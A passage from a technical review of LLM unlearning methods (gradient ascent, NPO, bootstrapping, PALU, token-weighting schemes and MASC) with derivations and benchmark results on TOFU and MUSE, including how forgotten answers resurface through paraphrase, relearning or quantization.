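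The outcome therefore depends heavily on the experimental settings, which may explain why published results for gradient ascent differ so much. In *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), removing 1% of the TOFU authors from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 lowered the model's utility score only from 0.624 to 0.599. In *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), removing 5% from a model of the same size lowered utility from 0.628 to 0.558. But that model had forgotten rather little, as it still scored 0.92 on a measure of exact memorisation, compared with 0.67 for the retrained model.

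Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) show the other extreme in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*. After gradient ascent on the data about 10% of the authors, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model answered a question about the professions of Takashi Nakamura's parents by repeating the word "always" until it reached the length limit. An 8-billion-parameter model did the same even on questions outside the forget set, about authors it should have remembered, real authors and general facts.

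Squeezing helps explain why the collapse takes this form. It concentrates each distribution on its most likely token, and large updates to shared parameters can make the same token the most likely in many contexts. Greedy decoding then appends that token to the text and keeps repeating it for as long as it remains the most likely next token. A collapsed classifier has no such loop. It may give every picture the same label, which is just as useless, but each label is valid and looks normal by itself.

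### What NPO repairs

Negative preference optimization (NPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, makes the push weaken as forgetting proceeds. They derived it from direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats the forgotten answer as the rejected one and leaves out the preferred one. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)}.$$

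Here $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $q$ is the prompt, $y$ is the whole answer, and $\mathbb{E}_{D_f}$ is the average over the forget set. The ratio $r$ starts at 1 and falls as the model forgets, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the experimenter chooses. Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this loss cannot go below zero.

Differentiating the loss for one answer gives

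$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid q),$$

which is the gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight. At the start the weight is 1 and the two methods coincide. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and each token of a twenty-token answer has become about a third as likely as before. Then $r$ is about $10^{-10}$ and the weight is 0.18. With $\beta = 1$ the weight would already be negligible. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

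The weight slows the movement but doesn't stop it. If gradient ascent lowered the logarithm of the answer's probability by exactly 1 at each step, the logarithm would fall by 1,000 in 1,000 steps. Integrating the weight above over the same number of steps, with $\beta = 0.1$, gives a fall of about 53. That is still a very large reduction in probability, but the fall grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that NPO approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

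In their experiments on TOFU, NPO combined with training on the retain set gave reasonable results even when the model had to forget half of the data, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth. NPO also did better than gradient ascent on an artificial two-class classification task, so the improvement isn't specific to language either. Zhai and colleagues compared the answers of unlearned models with those of the retrained model using a statistical test in which a perfect match scores 1. When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, gradient ascent scored $6 \times 10^{-11}$ and NPO scored 0.63.

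For any one answer, though, the weight is a single number that scales how far the logits move without changing the direction they move in. The suppressed token's logit still falls in proportion to $1-p_y$, and the others still rise in proportion to their own probabilities, so NPO shifts probability towards the same runner-up as gradient ascent does.

NPO's weight also depends on the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the opening word has become extremely unlikely, the weight is small at every position, including those where the model still readily predicts the fact it was meant to forget. Weighted gradient ascent, a related method, gives each token its own weight based on that token's current probability. However, it had a lower overall score than NPO in eight of nine comparisons by Li and colleagues on TOFU.

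### The answer comes back in other words

Li and colleagues tested what information remains after NPO, using the same 1-billion-parameter model as in the "always" example and again removing 10% of the TOFU authors. One of the forgotten questions was which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in. The original model answered that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, it answered "She mainly writes in English."

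They scored both failures on three standard measures, where a lower score is supposed to mean more complete forgetting. Probability is how likely the model is to produce the original answer, ROUGE-L measures how much the model's output overlaps with that answer in wording, and the truth ratio compares the probabilities the model assigns to true and false answers.

| Reply | Probability | ROUGE-L | Truth ratio |
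|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, on Hsiao's language | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| NPO: "She mainly writes in English." | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Gradient ascent: "always always always…" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All three measures are misleading here, because the broken model scores perfectly and the model that gave the right answer appears to have forgotten much of it. Li and colleagues call the second case spurious unlearning. The example alone is weak evidence, because "English" is an easy guess that a model might make without ever having seen Hsiao's biography.

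Their next experiment addresses this objection by including the retrained model. They generated a variety of answers from the original model with beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial texts at each step. They split the answers by probability into a top 20%, a middle 40% and a bottom 40%, and had another language model rate how close each was in meaning to the original answer. The most likely answers were also the closest in meaning. After NPO, the model's answers were almost as close as the top group and closer than the middle one, while the retrained model's answers were much further away. Lucky guesses can't explain that difference, since the retrained model has the same chance to guess.

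Li and colleagues also tracked the probabilities of the three groups during training. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first made the top group more likely and the original answer less likely, as the squeezing effect would predict. The top group later lost its probability under gradient ascent, as the whole model broke down, but kept its gains under NPO. The stability that makes NPO better than gradient ascent therefore also preserves the paraphrases.

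Such an experiment can sample only a few of the possible outputs. With a ten-label classifier, a researcher can track all ten probabilities and see where the lost probability went. Ren notes that this is infeasible for all possible responses and instead tracks 14 chosen types, such as rewordings and scrambled sentences. The answers that Li and colleagues studied are also a sample of those the original model was likely to give, so other paraphrases may have gained probability without being observed.

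### Suppressing the runners-up as well

If probability moves to the model's next most likely answers, one remedy is to suppress those too. Li and colleagues propose two ways of doing this. They call the general approach bootstrapping because it uses the model's own predictions as extra material to forget.

The token-level version, BS-T, changes what the training suppresses at each position. Gradient ascent puts all its pressure on the actual token. BS-T divides the pressure according to

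$$t = (1-\lambda)\, e_y + \lambda\, q,$$

where $e_y$ gives everything to the actual token, and $q$ consists of the model's current probabilities for its $k$ likeliest tokens, rescaled to sum to one. Li and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.6 and of $k$ from 5 to 50. Working through the derivative as before, each logit changes by

$$z_v \leftarrow z_v + \eta\,(p_v - t_v).$$

BS-T does less than its description suggests. Where the model is confident, the $k$ most likely tokens hold nearly all the probability, so $q$ is almost identical to $p$ and BS-T acts like a slower gradient ascent, changing the logits by about $(1-\lambda)$ times as much. In the example of the novelist's birthplace, with $\lambda = 0.5$, Quito's logit still rises, by about 0.10 instead of 0.20, and Lima's falls by about half as much as it did under gradient ascent. The runner-up's logit falls only if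 $\lambda$ is larger than the total probability of the $k$ most likely tokens. (The theorem in the paper's main text has a sign that would imply a different result, but its proof in the appendix agrees with the formula here.) BS-T can do more where the probabilities are spread widely, or if $q$ is flattened first, an option the paper mentions.

The sequence-level version, BS-S, deals with paraphrases more directly. For each forgotten question, it samples between one and five confident answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. If the model replies "She mainly writes in English", training then suppresses "English" in that sentence too. The method can sample once before training, or repeatedly during training to catch new answers as they become likely. A few samples cover only a small share of the possible phrasings, so the method still relies on shared parameters to spread the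 effect to the rest. It may also suppress harmless sentences that the model happened to produce.

Li and colleagues report that both versions steadily lowered the probability of the original answer and of the most likely alternatives. For BS-T, the formula at a single position doesn't explain this, so the cause is probably how updates at different positions interact, or the settings used. Compared with earlier methods, both versions gave replies that a language-model judge rated as more natural and more different from the forgotten answers.

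The main comparison on TOFU combined a score for forgetting with a score for the model's remaining abilities and fluency. Higher scores are better. All the unlearning methods also included training on the retain set.

| Authors forgotten | Model size | NPO | BS-T | BS-S | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1B | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 3B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 8B | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
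| 5% | 1B | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 3B | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 5% | 8B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 1% | 1B | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 1% | 3B | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 1% | 8B | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

BS-S beats NPO in every row, though only by 0.01 for the larger models when they forget 10% of the authors. BS-T usually gains little or nothing, which fits the calculation above. Both fall well short of the retrained model when the larger models forget only 1% of the authors. The scores also understate how much NPO fails to remove. With 10% to forget, the 8-billion-parameter model after NPO has the same forgetting score as the retrained model, 0.57, even though NPO's answers in the experiment with the smaller model stayed much closer in meaning to the forgotten ones.

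The results are different on multiple-choice tests. Li and colleagues also tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from a 7-billion-parameter model, and tested it with four-option questions, on which guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25. NPO already lowered accuracy to 0.27 in biology and 0.30 in security, and BS-S lowered it to 0.26 and 0.27. BS-S had a larger advantage in preserving general knowledge, on which the model scored 0.58 originally, 0.44 after NPO and 0.54 after BS-S. A model can't paraphrase on a multiple-choice test, so these results don't show whether BS-S prevents paraphrases better than NPO.

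Another approach is to give the lost probability somewhere better to go, as the replacement targets of the previous section do. Pang and colleagues, for example, combine gradient ascent with training on ordinary answers. Zhai and colleagues instead try to leave the model without a favourite. They object that suppressing one token may just shift its probability to a synonym, so that the model remains as confident as before. Their method, PALU, takes the $K$ tokens that the original model found likeliest at a position and trains their logits towards a common value $c$, using the loss

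$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{top } K} (z_i - c)^2.$$

Equal logits give the $K$ tokens equal probabilities, so no single runner-up receives all the probability removed from the old answer. A low value of $c$ also makes the whole group less likely relative to the rest of the vocabulary. But the old answer is still one of the candidates. If Lima, Quito and Cusco become equally likely and nothing else is plausible, a model that samples its answers will still output Lima a third of the time.

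In a test of forgetting 5% of the TOFU authors with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, PALU scored 0.71 on the statistical comparison with the retrained model, and NPO scored 0.63. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the scores were 0.92 and 0.63. General performance was slightly better after PALU than after NPO on both models. These gains can't be attributed to flattening alone, because PALU applies it only to the first few tokens of each sensitive passage and also trains the model to keep its original predictions for ordinary words.

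## Which tokens in a text carry what is to be forgotten?

A classifier's training example has one label, so nobody has to choose which part of the output to suppress. A forget sequence has many tokens, and the model needs most of them for other texts. One question in TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, asks for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain day in 1956. The answer begins "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City", repeats the rest of the question, and ends with "is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti". Only the last three of its 22 words add new information.

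Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, call words like these three "keyword tokens" and the generic phrasing around them "template tokens". The usual loss for a text adds up one term per token, so it treats both kinds alike. Suppose gradient ascent has to make this answer a million times less likely, and count each word as one token. Training could make only the name less likely, by a factor of a million. Or it could make each of the 19 template tokens about half as likely, because $2.07^{19} \approx 10^6$. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the second the model is worse at writing an ordinary English sentence and would still end it with the right name.

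### Forgetting the phrasing instead of the name

To see what happens in practice, Yoon and colleagues made a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget ten of the 200 TOFU authors and followed the questions that ask for their names. They compared the average loss on the two kinds of token:

$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{template}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{keyword}}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means training has suppressed both kinds equally, and a high ratio means it has mostly suppressed the template. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning. The paper attributes this to repetition, since questions about names and their answers follow nearly the same pattern for every author. The updates therefore concentrate on that pattern and suppress the names too little.

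In a further test, Yoon and colleagues gave the unlearned model the question and the opening of the answer, up to and including "is", so it only had to supply the name. It gave the exact full name about 90% of the time at every stage of unlearning, more often than when it had to write the whole answer. An image classifier doesn't have this weakness, because it outputs only a label, with no text before it that a user could supply.

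The names can also come back without this kind of prompting. In benign relearning, further training on harmless text restores content a model seemed to have forgotten, even though the text doesn't contain the answers. A common explanation was that the text shares a topic with the forgotten content. Yoon and colleagues tested this against another explanation, that the two have similar phrasing, by training unlearned models on one of two sets of questions. The first set contained other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the second contained questions asking for the full names of authors the model should still remember. The table gives the share of forgotten names that came back exactly.

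| Further training steps | Same authors, other questions | Other authors, same phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

The first set had no effect, even though its questions contained the forgotten names. The retrained model never produced a forgotten name after training on either set, so the names the unlearned model produced must have come from what unlearning had left in it. Training on the same phrasing makes the template likely again, and the name then follows as it did before. Models that had learned to refuse these questions recovered the names even faster, producing nearly all of them within a few steps.

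Yoon and colleagues found similar results outside TOFU. They used gradient ascent to make a model unlearn Harry Potter trivia, then trained it on questions about other fictional worlds, such as the date of Frodo Baggins's birthday. Its answers about Harry Potter recovered, while training on a description of the character that contained several of the answers had little effect. These tests are harder to interpret than those on TOFU because some scores ended up higher than before unlearning, so part of the recovery may just reflect practice at answering short questions.

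They also made a model forget a collection of biomedical articles, then trained it on sentences from one article with most of the technical terms replaced by nonsense, so that "caravans" contained a "basilican motif". After about 24 training steps, the model answered questions about the original passage almost as well as before unlearning. But the altered sentences still named the enzyme the passage was about, so the replacements did not remove the topic entirely.

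### Paraphrasing the questions first

If rigid phrasing causes the problem, varying the phrasing should reduce it. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each question about a name before unlearning, which they called syntactic diversification. For example, one reworded question asks whether the reader knows which future author was born in Kuwait City on a particular date. They discarded rewordings that changed the meaning or were too similar to one another. They did not reword the answers, which kept their original template.

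Unlearning on the reworded questions kept the loss ratio close to 1. When Yoon and colleagues again supplied the opening of the answer, the model gave the name 30% of the time after 25 steps of unlearning and never at the later stages they tested. After 50 steps, training on similarly phrased questions no longer recovered any names. Paraphrases from Llama 3 8B, a smaller open model, worked nearly as well as those from GPT-4o.

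The model also kept more of its other abilities, which the paper attributes to needing fewer steps to forget. An average of three standard measures rose from 0.16 to 0.31 on the authors it should remember and from 0.40 to 0.49 on real authors, and stayed at about 0.61 on general facts. The model still lost a great deal, since its average probability for correct answers about the authors it should remember was only 0.06, compared with 0.004 without the rewording.

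### Weighting by uncertainty

Another approach leaves the text alone and gives each token its own weight $w_t$ in the forgetting loss:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \log p(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}).$$

Training lowers this sum. If every weight is 1, this is plain gradient ascent. Ideally the three tokens of the name would have a weight of 1 and the rest 0, but a large forget set doesn't come with such labels. SHRED picks the tokens that the model found hardest to predict. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, use the uncertainty of the model's whole prediction at each position instead, which they measure by its entropy:

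$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid q, y_{<t}) \log p(v \mid q, y_{<t}), \qquad w_t = \frac{T\, H_t}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} H_j}.$$

The entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token and grows as more tokens become plausible. The assumption is that several tokens are plausible at a position that carries information, such as different first names, while grammar usually leaves little choice.

Weighting tokens by entropy can work even though a model is rarely uncertain about something it has memorised, because the weights depend only on relative entropy. Before unlearning, the model that Koh and colleagues examined gave the informative tokens in the forget set an average probability of 0.96. A token with a probability of 0.96 has an entropy of roughly 0.2, and one with a probability of 0.999 has about 0.01. If those are the values for the name and the template in the 22-word answer, each name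 token gets a weight of 5.6 and each template token 0.28. The method fails if the entropy is as low for the name as for the template.

Koh and colleagues compared entropy weighting with uniform gradient ascent and NPO when removing 10% of the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark. The table gives p-values from a statistical test comparing each resulting model with one retrained without those authors. A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the two.

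| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Entropy weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.00002 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.0000007 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

Entropy weighting did better than uniform gradient ascent on all three models, but on the largest it failed the test, while NPO passed. Entropy weighting reduced general performance by 2% to 4%, compared with 4% to 7% for NPO. On the smallest model, it also lowered the average probability of the informative tokens to 0.415, the same as in the retrained model, while gradient ascent left it at 0.578 and NPO at 0.568. The retrained model's figure is far above zero because some of these tokens are easy to guess, especially given the earlier part of a name or phrase, so driving their probability to zero would overshoot.

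### Hiding the question's nouns

Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, accept that a well-memorised fact can have low entropy, so they add a second signal. Their method, TokenUnlearn, hides the nouns in the question and measures how much this changes the log-probability of each answer token:

$$\Delta_t = \left| \log p(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid \tilde{q}, y_{<t}) \right|,$$

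where $\tilde{q}$ is the question without its nouns. If hiding them cuts the probability of a token from 0.95 to 0.001, its score is 6.9. If the probability only falls from 0.98 to 0.97, the score is 0.01. The assumption is that tokens expressing the fact depend on what the question is about, whereas grammatical words don't. The method rescales this score and the entropy to run from 0 to 1, combines them with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and applies the forgetting loss only to the top 20% of tokens. A softer version keeps all the tokens but gives those with higher scores more weight.

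This rule could go wrong on the answer about the Kuwaiti author. "Kuwait City" becomes hard to predict when the nouns in the question are hidden, so it should score highly, although repeating the birthplace reveals nothing. The answer also repeats the birthplace and date before it gives the name, so hiding them in the question may not make the name much harder to predict. Wu and Zhou warn that the scores may be less precise when a text expresses a fact without explicit nouns, for instance through pronouns.

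Selecting tokens nevertheless improved all four forgetting methods tested on TOFU. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a measure of how readily the model reproduced the answers it was meant to forget word for word fell from 0.81 to 0.21 with ordinary NPO and to 0.08 with selection. The same measure for answers it was meant to remember fell from 0.84 to 0.47 with ordinary NPO and to 0.66 with selection. General performance barely differed, at 0.60 and 0.61. Selecting 10% of tokens left the model with more of the content it was meant to forget than selecting 20% did, and selecting 60% gave results close to treating all tokens alike. Applying the forgetting training to fewer tokens could explain why the retained answers were damaged less, but it wouldn't explain why forgetting improved too.

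The gains from selection were smaller when Wu and Zhou removed hazardous knowledge. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology was 64.1% for the original Llama 2 model, 34.7% after NPO and 32.8% after NPO with selection. Adding selection to gradient ascent lowered accuracy only from 42.2% to 42.1%. With both methods, the model kept slightly more general knowledge when selection was used.

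### The signal-to-noise argument

Wu and Zhou also give a theoretical reason why selection should help. Each token's loss has a gradient, which is a direction in which training moves the parameters. They suppose that some directions, forming a subspace $U$, remove the targeted knowledge, and that movement at right angles to $U$ only disturbs the rest of the model. If $\hat{g}$ is the total update, $P_U\hat{g}$ is its component in $U$ and $P_{U^\perp}\hat{g}$ is the rest, then

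$$\text{SNR}(\hat{g}) = \frac{\lVert P_U\, \hat{g} \rVert^2}{\lVert P_{U^\perp}\, \hat{g} \rVert^2}$$

is the ratio of useful to harmful movement. Suppose that in the 22-word answer only the three name tokens contribute useful movement, and that every token adds an equal and independent amount of noise. Dropping the other 19 tokens leaves the signal unchanged and reduces the noise from 22 units to 3, so the ratio improves about sevenfold. In general it grows in proportion to $T/|K|$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $|K|$ the number that matter.

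The premises already contain much of this conclusion. The argument assumes that the average gradient of a critical token lies entirely in $U$ and that the average gradient of any other token lies entirely outside it. It also assumes that the selection rule has found all the critical tokens and that the other tokens produce most of the noise. It can therefore explain why selection helps if the rule is right, but gives no evidence that a particular rule is right.

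One experiment suggests that unwanted words and general words cannot be separated so cleanly. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT sort the words of the forget set into unwanted words, such as names and places, and general words, then applied NPO only to the unwanted ones. The loss on the general words rose anyway, presumably because both kinds of word depend on the same parameters. When the model had to forget 5% of the TOFU authors, its general performance fell by 74%, not much less than the fall of about 86% (from 0.76 to 0.11) under ordinary NPO.

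Leaving a word out of the forgetting loss therefore doesn't protect it. Zhou and colleagues added a preservation loss that trains the model in the ordinary way to keep predicting the general words. This kept the loss on those words low and made general performance decline much more slowly. They also replaced NPO with a loss that directly lowers the logits of the unwanted words, because NPO also raises the logits of other words. With both changes, the model kept about 70% of its general performance even when it was trained to forget 10% of the authors.

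### Learning the weights from the retain set

Training on retained text can also help decide which tokens to suppress. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, start from the idea that a token is safe to suppress if a model can do so and still perform as well as possible on the retain set. No retained text requires the model to name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti after that question. But the answers about other authors also need "is" before a name, so suppressing it should be costly. For token $i$ they define the retain conflict

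$$\kappa_i = \min_\theta \left[\, R(\theta) - R^* + \ell_i(\theta) - \ell_{\min} \right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $R(\theta)$ is the loss on the retain set and $R^*$ its lowest possible value, and $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the forgetting loss on the token and $\ell_{\min}$ its lowest possible value. A conflict of zero means that some model can forget the token completely at no cost to the retain set.

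Their theorem assumes that a model can suppress all the fact-bearing tokens together with little conflict, while every structural token has a clearly larger conflict by itself. Training must also use the right number of tokens. Under these conditions, the best joint choice of parameters and tokens selects exactly the fact-bearing ones. Computing each $\kappa_i$ would take a separate optimisation, so the practical method, Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning (ATWU), learns an approximation. It gives each token the weight

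$$w_t = \sigma(\langle a, h_t \rangle),$$

where $h_t$ is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, $a$ is a list of learned coefficients, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. All the weights start at one half. Training then alternates between updating the model and updating $a$, and extra terms in the loss push each weight towards 0 or 1 and their average towards a chosen share.

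Learning the coefficients depends on forgetting that is already under way. Yüce and colleagues found that the coefficients failed to locate the facts when trained on a model that still remembered the forget set perfectly, but succeeded when trained on a model that had never seen it.

Yüce and colleagues had a language model grade answers to several paraphrases of each forgotten question and used the worst case. Their main score is the percentage drop in correct answers about authors to be forgotten minus the percentage drop for authors to be remembered, so 100 is perfect. In a separate test on real public figures, adding learned weights to four forgetting losses raised the score by 6 to 16 points.

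One experiment separates the choice of tokens from the choice of loss when making a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model forget 10% of the TOFU authors. It uses two losses, gradient ascent and the saturated loss of weighted gradient ascent. The saturated loss pushes down a token's probability less strongly as the token becomes unlikely.

| Tokens weighted by | Gradient ascent | Saturated loss |
|---|---|---|
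| Nothing (uniform) | 24.8 | 41.5 |
| ATWU's learned scores | 27.2 | 58.5 |
| Correct labels | 39.5 | 86.2 |

Gradient ascent with correct labels did slightly worse than the saturated loss without token selection. Finding the right tokens therefore solves only part of the problem, since an unbounded push on them still damages the model. Correct labels raised the score by 15 points with gradient ascent and by 45 with the saturated loss. A modified loss that pushes less on uncertain tokens raised ATWU's score from 58.5 to 78.1.

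ATWU is much weaker when there is little data to learn from. When the same model had to forget only two authors, ATWU scored 29.5, while a method that trains the model to prefer refusals scored 72.2.

### Do the rules find the same tokens?

Rules for choosing tokens often disagree about which ones matter. Weighted gradient ascent gives the most weight to the tokens the model is most confident about, and another published rule does the opposite. A rule that selects all nouns also selects words that merely repeat the question, such as "author" and the author's name in an answer about the author's genre.

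How good the entropy rule looks depends on who tests it. Koh and colleagues show an answer about the professions of an author's parents, in which the rule highlights "Wait" and "Opt", the first pieces of "Waiter" and "Optometrist". For what appears to be the same answer, Yüce and colleagues show that the rule also highlights "respectable", "both" and "had".

Both papers measured how well different rules separate fact-bearing tokens from the rest. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen fact-bearing token scores higher than a randomly chosen structural one, so guessing gives 50%. In the comparison by Koh and colleagues, entropy beat every other rule by at least 6 percentage points. In the comparison by Yüce and colleagues, entropy scored about 67%, the same as selecting nouns, and ATWU scored 75%. The two papers used different labels, and which tokens count as fact-bearing depends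 partly on who labelled the text.

Better token selection doesn't always produce better forgetting either. Weighted gradient ascent scored 33% at ranking tokens, worse than guessing, yet its overall score of 41.5 was slightly above entropy weighting's 39.4. Entropy weighting used plain gradient ascent in that comparison and scored almost the same as gradient ascent with correct labels (39.5). The loss seems to have limited its score more than the choice of tokens did.

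### Facts without a keyword

TOFU suits token selection unusually well because many of its answers end in a name, a place or a profession that is easy to mark as the part to forget. Other facts are not contained in any single word. "She lives in the red house opposite the school" may reveal a person's address, but every word in it is harmless and common. Suppressing only "red" leaves most of the information in place, and suppressing "school" everywhere would damage the model. The weights described above apply to a token in its context, so they could in principle suppress "school" only at the end of this sentence. But then the rule has to identify an ordinary word as sensitive, and someone has to decide how much of the sentence is secret. For a copyrighted passage, the thing to remove may be the order of the words rather than any particular word.

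Results on real prose are mixed. Zhou and colleagues tried their word selection on the MUSE benchmark, whose novels were too long for ChatGPT to label, so they used DistilBERT, a small language model. They hid one word at a time and marked it as unwanted if DistilBERT could not guess it. This finds surprising words, which need not be the ones that carry a fact. On the news articles, the method removed too little. The model's score on questions about the forgotten content fell only from 63.7 to 54.7, while the retrained model scored 31.7. A simplified version of NPO without word selection did about as well, with 53.0. On the Harry Potter novels, word selection removed too much. The score fell to 3.0, far below the retrained model's 30.1, and the score for knowledge that the model should have kept fell from 69.4 to 40.2.

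## Why can a model stop reciting a text and still know what it says?

It is easy to make a language model forget how to recite a passage, because it produces text one token at a time and must get every token right. Even a small chance of error at each of many tokens makes a perfect recital unlikely. If a model gives each correct token of a fifty-token passage a probability of 0.9 and samples its output, it will reproduce the passage about once in 194 attempts. A classifier answers in a single step, so if it gives a label a probability of 0.9, it outputs that label.

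### A bound on recitation

Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, turn this observation into a bound and build an unlearning method on it, called margin self-correction (MASC). Take a text of $T$ tokens. Suppose that, under teacher forcing, the model gives the true next token a probability of at most $\rho$ at a share of at least $1-\alpha$ of the positions. Then

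$$p(y \mid q) \le \rho^{\lceil (1-\alpha)T \rceil},$$

where the brackets round up to a whole number. The proof is short. In the chain-rule product, the factors at those positions are at most $\rho$, and all the others are at most 1.

With $\rho = 0.9$, $T = 50$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the condition holds at 45 positions and the bound is $0.9^{45} \approx 0.009$. The bound is strong for long passages, falling to about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ for a 500-token text. But it is 0.73 for a three-token name, which makes it nearly useless for short answers.

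The bound also applies only to sampling. A token with a probability of 0.9 is always the likeliest one, so a model that just meets the condition in this example could still recite the whole passage under greedy decoding. MASC therefore compares the true token with its closest rivals. At each position it takes the $k$ likeliest other tokens, a set $S$, and computes the margin

$$m = z_y - \log \sum_{v \in S} e^{z_v}.$$

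If these $k+1$ tokens were the whole vocabulary, the true token's probability would be $1/(1+e^{-m})$. That probability is at most $\rho$ exactly when $m$ is at most $\log(\rho/(1-\rho))$. Including the rest of the vocabulary can only lower the true token's probability, so the bound still holds.

In the earlier example, Lima has a probability of 0.70, Quito 0.20 and Cusco 0.05. With $k = 2$ and $\rho = 0.7$, Lima's share among the three is 0.74. Its margin of 1.03 exceeds the threshold of 0.85, so training lowers Lima's logit and raises the other two in proportion to their shares. Quito still gains most, as in the squeezing effect. But the push stops once the margin is a set distance below the threshold, whereas in NPO it only fades. A second loss keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones.

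MASC also uses the margin to decide when to stop training. It regularly checks 8 to 16 texts from the forget set and stops once the average share of positions above the threshold is at most $\alpha$. For TOFU, Di Gennaro and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.7 and $\alpha$ to 0.475, so nearly half the tokens may remain easy to predict. For a fifty-token text that meets this condition, the bound is still only 0.00007. Because the rule averages over a small sample, some texts may not meet the condition.

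Stopping early saves a lot of time. MASC took 88 seconds on one GPU to make a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 forget 10% of the TOFU authors, while six other methods took between 305 and 983 seconds. The overlap in wording between the model's replies and the forgotten answers was 0.37, close to the retrained model's 0.40, compared with 0.63 for NPO. General performance rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.67. However, a statistical test still easily distinguished the resulting model from the retrained one ($p \approx 3 \times 10^{-7}$).

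Di Gennaro and colleagues also studied the effect of size by training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on TOFU. Before unlearning, the overlap between the models' answers and the correct ones grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.269 for the original questions and 0.111 for paraphrased ones. From the smallest model to the largest, the first score about doubles and the second rises by about a third, so larger models mainly become better at reproducing the exact text. After unlearning, both scores were about the same at every size, and the larger models kept more of what they were meant to keep. These results give no sign that larger models are harder to make forget, except that unlearning them takes more computation, but the range of sizes is narrow and the first score was close to its maximum at 7 billion parameters.

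### A fact has many wordings

A model's ability to recite a text and its knowledge of what the text says don't always decline together. The table shows Di Gennaro and colleagues' results on the news articles in the MUSE benchmark. SimNPO is a version of NPO that adjusts for text length and doesn't use the original model as a reference.

| Model | Reciting forgotten articles | Questions about forgotten articles | Questions about retained articles |
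|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57 | 66 | 55 |
| NPO with retain training | 6 | 52 | 44 |
| SimNPO | 8 | 46 | 37 |
| MASC | 1 | 19 | 23 |
| Retrained | 20 | 33 | 55 |

The retrained model never saw the articles, but it still scores 20 for recitation because some of the words in a news story can be guessed. After NPO, the model recites the articles less well than the retrained model but answers many more questions about them. MASC removes more of that knowledge, but it also removes more than half of what the model knew about the retained articles. The gap between recitation and knowledge isn't inevitable. On the Harry Potter novels, MASC cut recitation from 99.7 to 0.9 and brought the score on questions about them to 30.9, almost the same as the retrained model's 30.3, with little loss of other knowledge.

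Even a model that has stopped reciting a text may start again. SimNPO lowered the score for reciting the novels to zero, but the score rose back to 71 when Di Gennaro and colleagues rounded the model's parameters to 4 bits, a common way to save memory. With MASC, the score stayed at 0.9 after the same rounding.

The bound explains why recitation is the easier target. Let $S_f$ be the set of all replies to a question $q$ that state a fact $f$. The probability that the model reveals the fact is

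$$P(f \mid q) = \sum_{y \in S_f} p(y \mid q).$$

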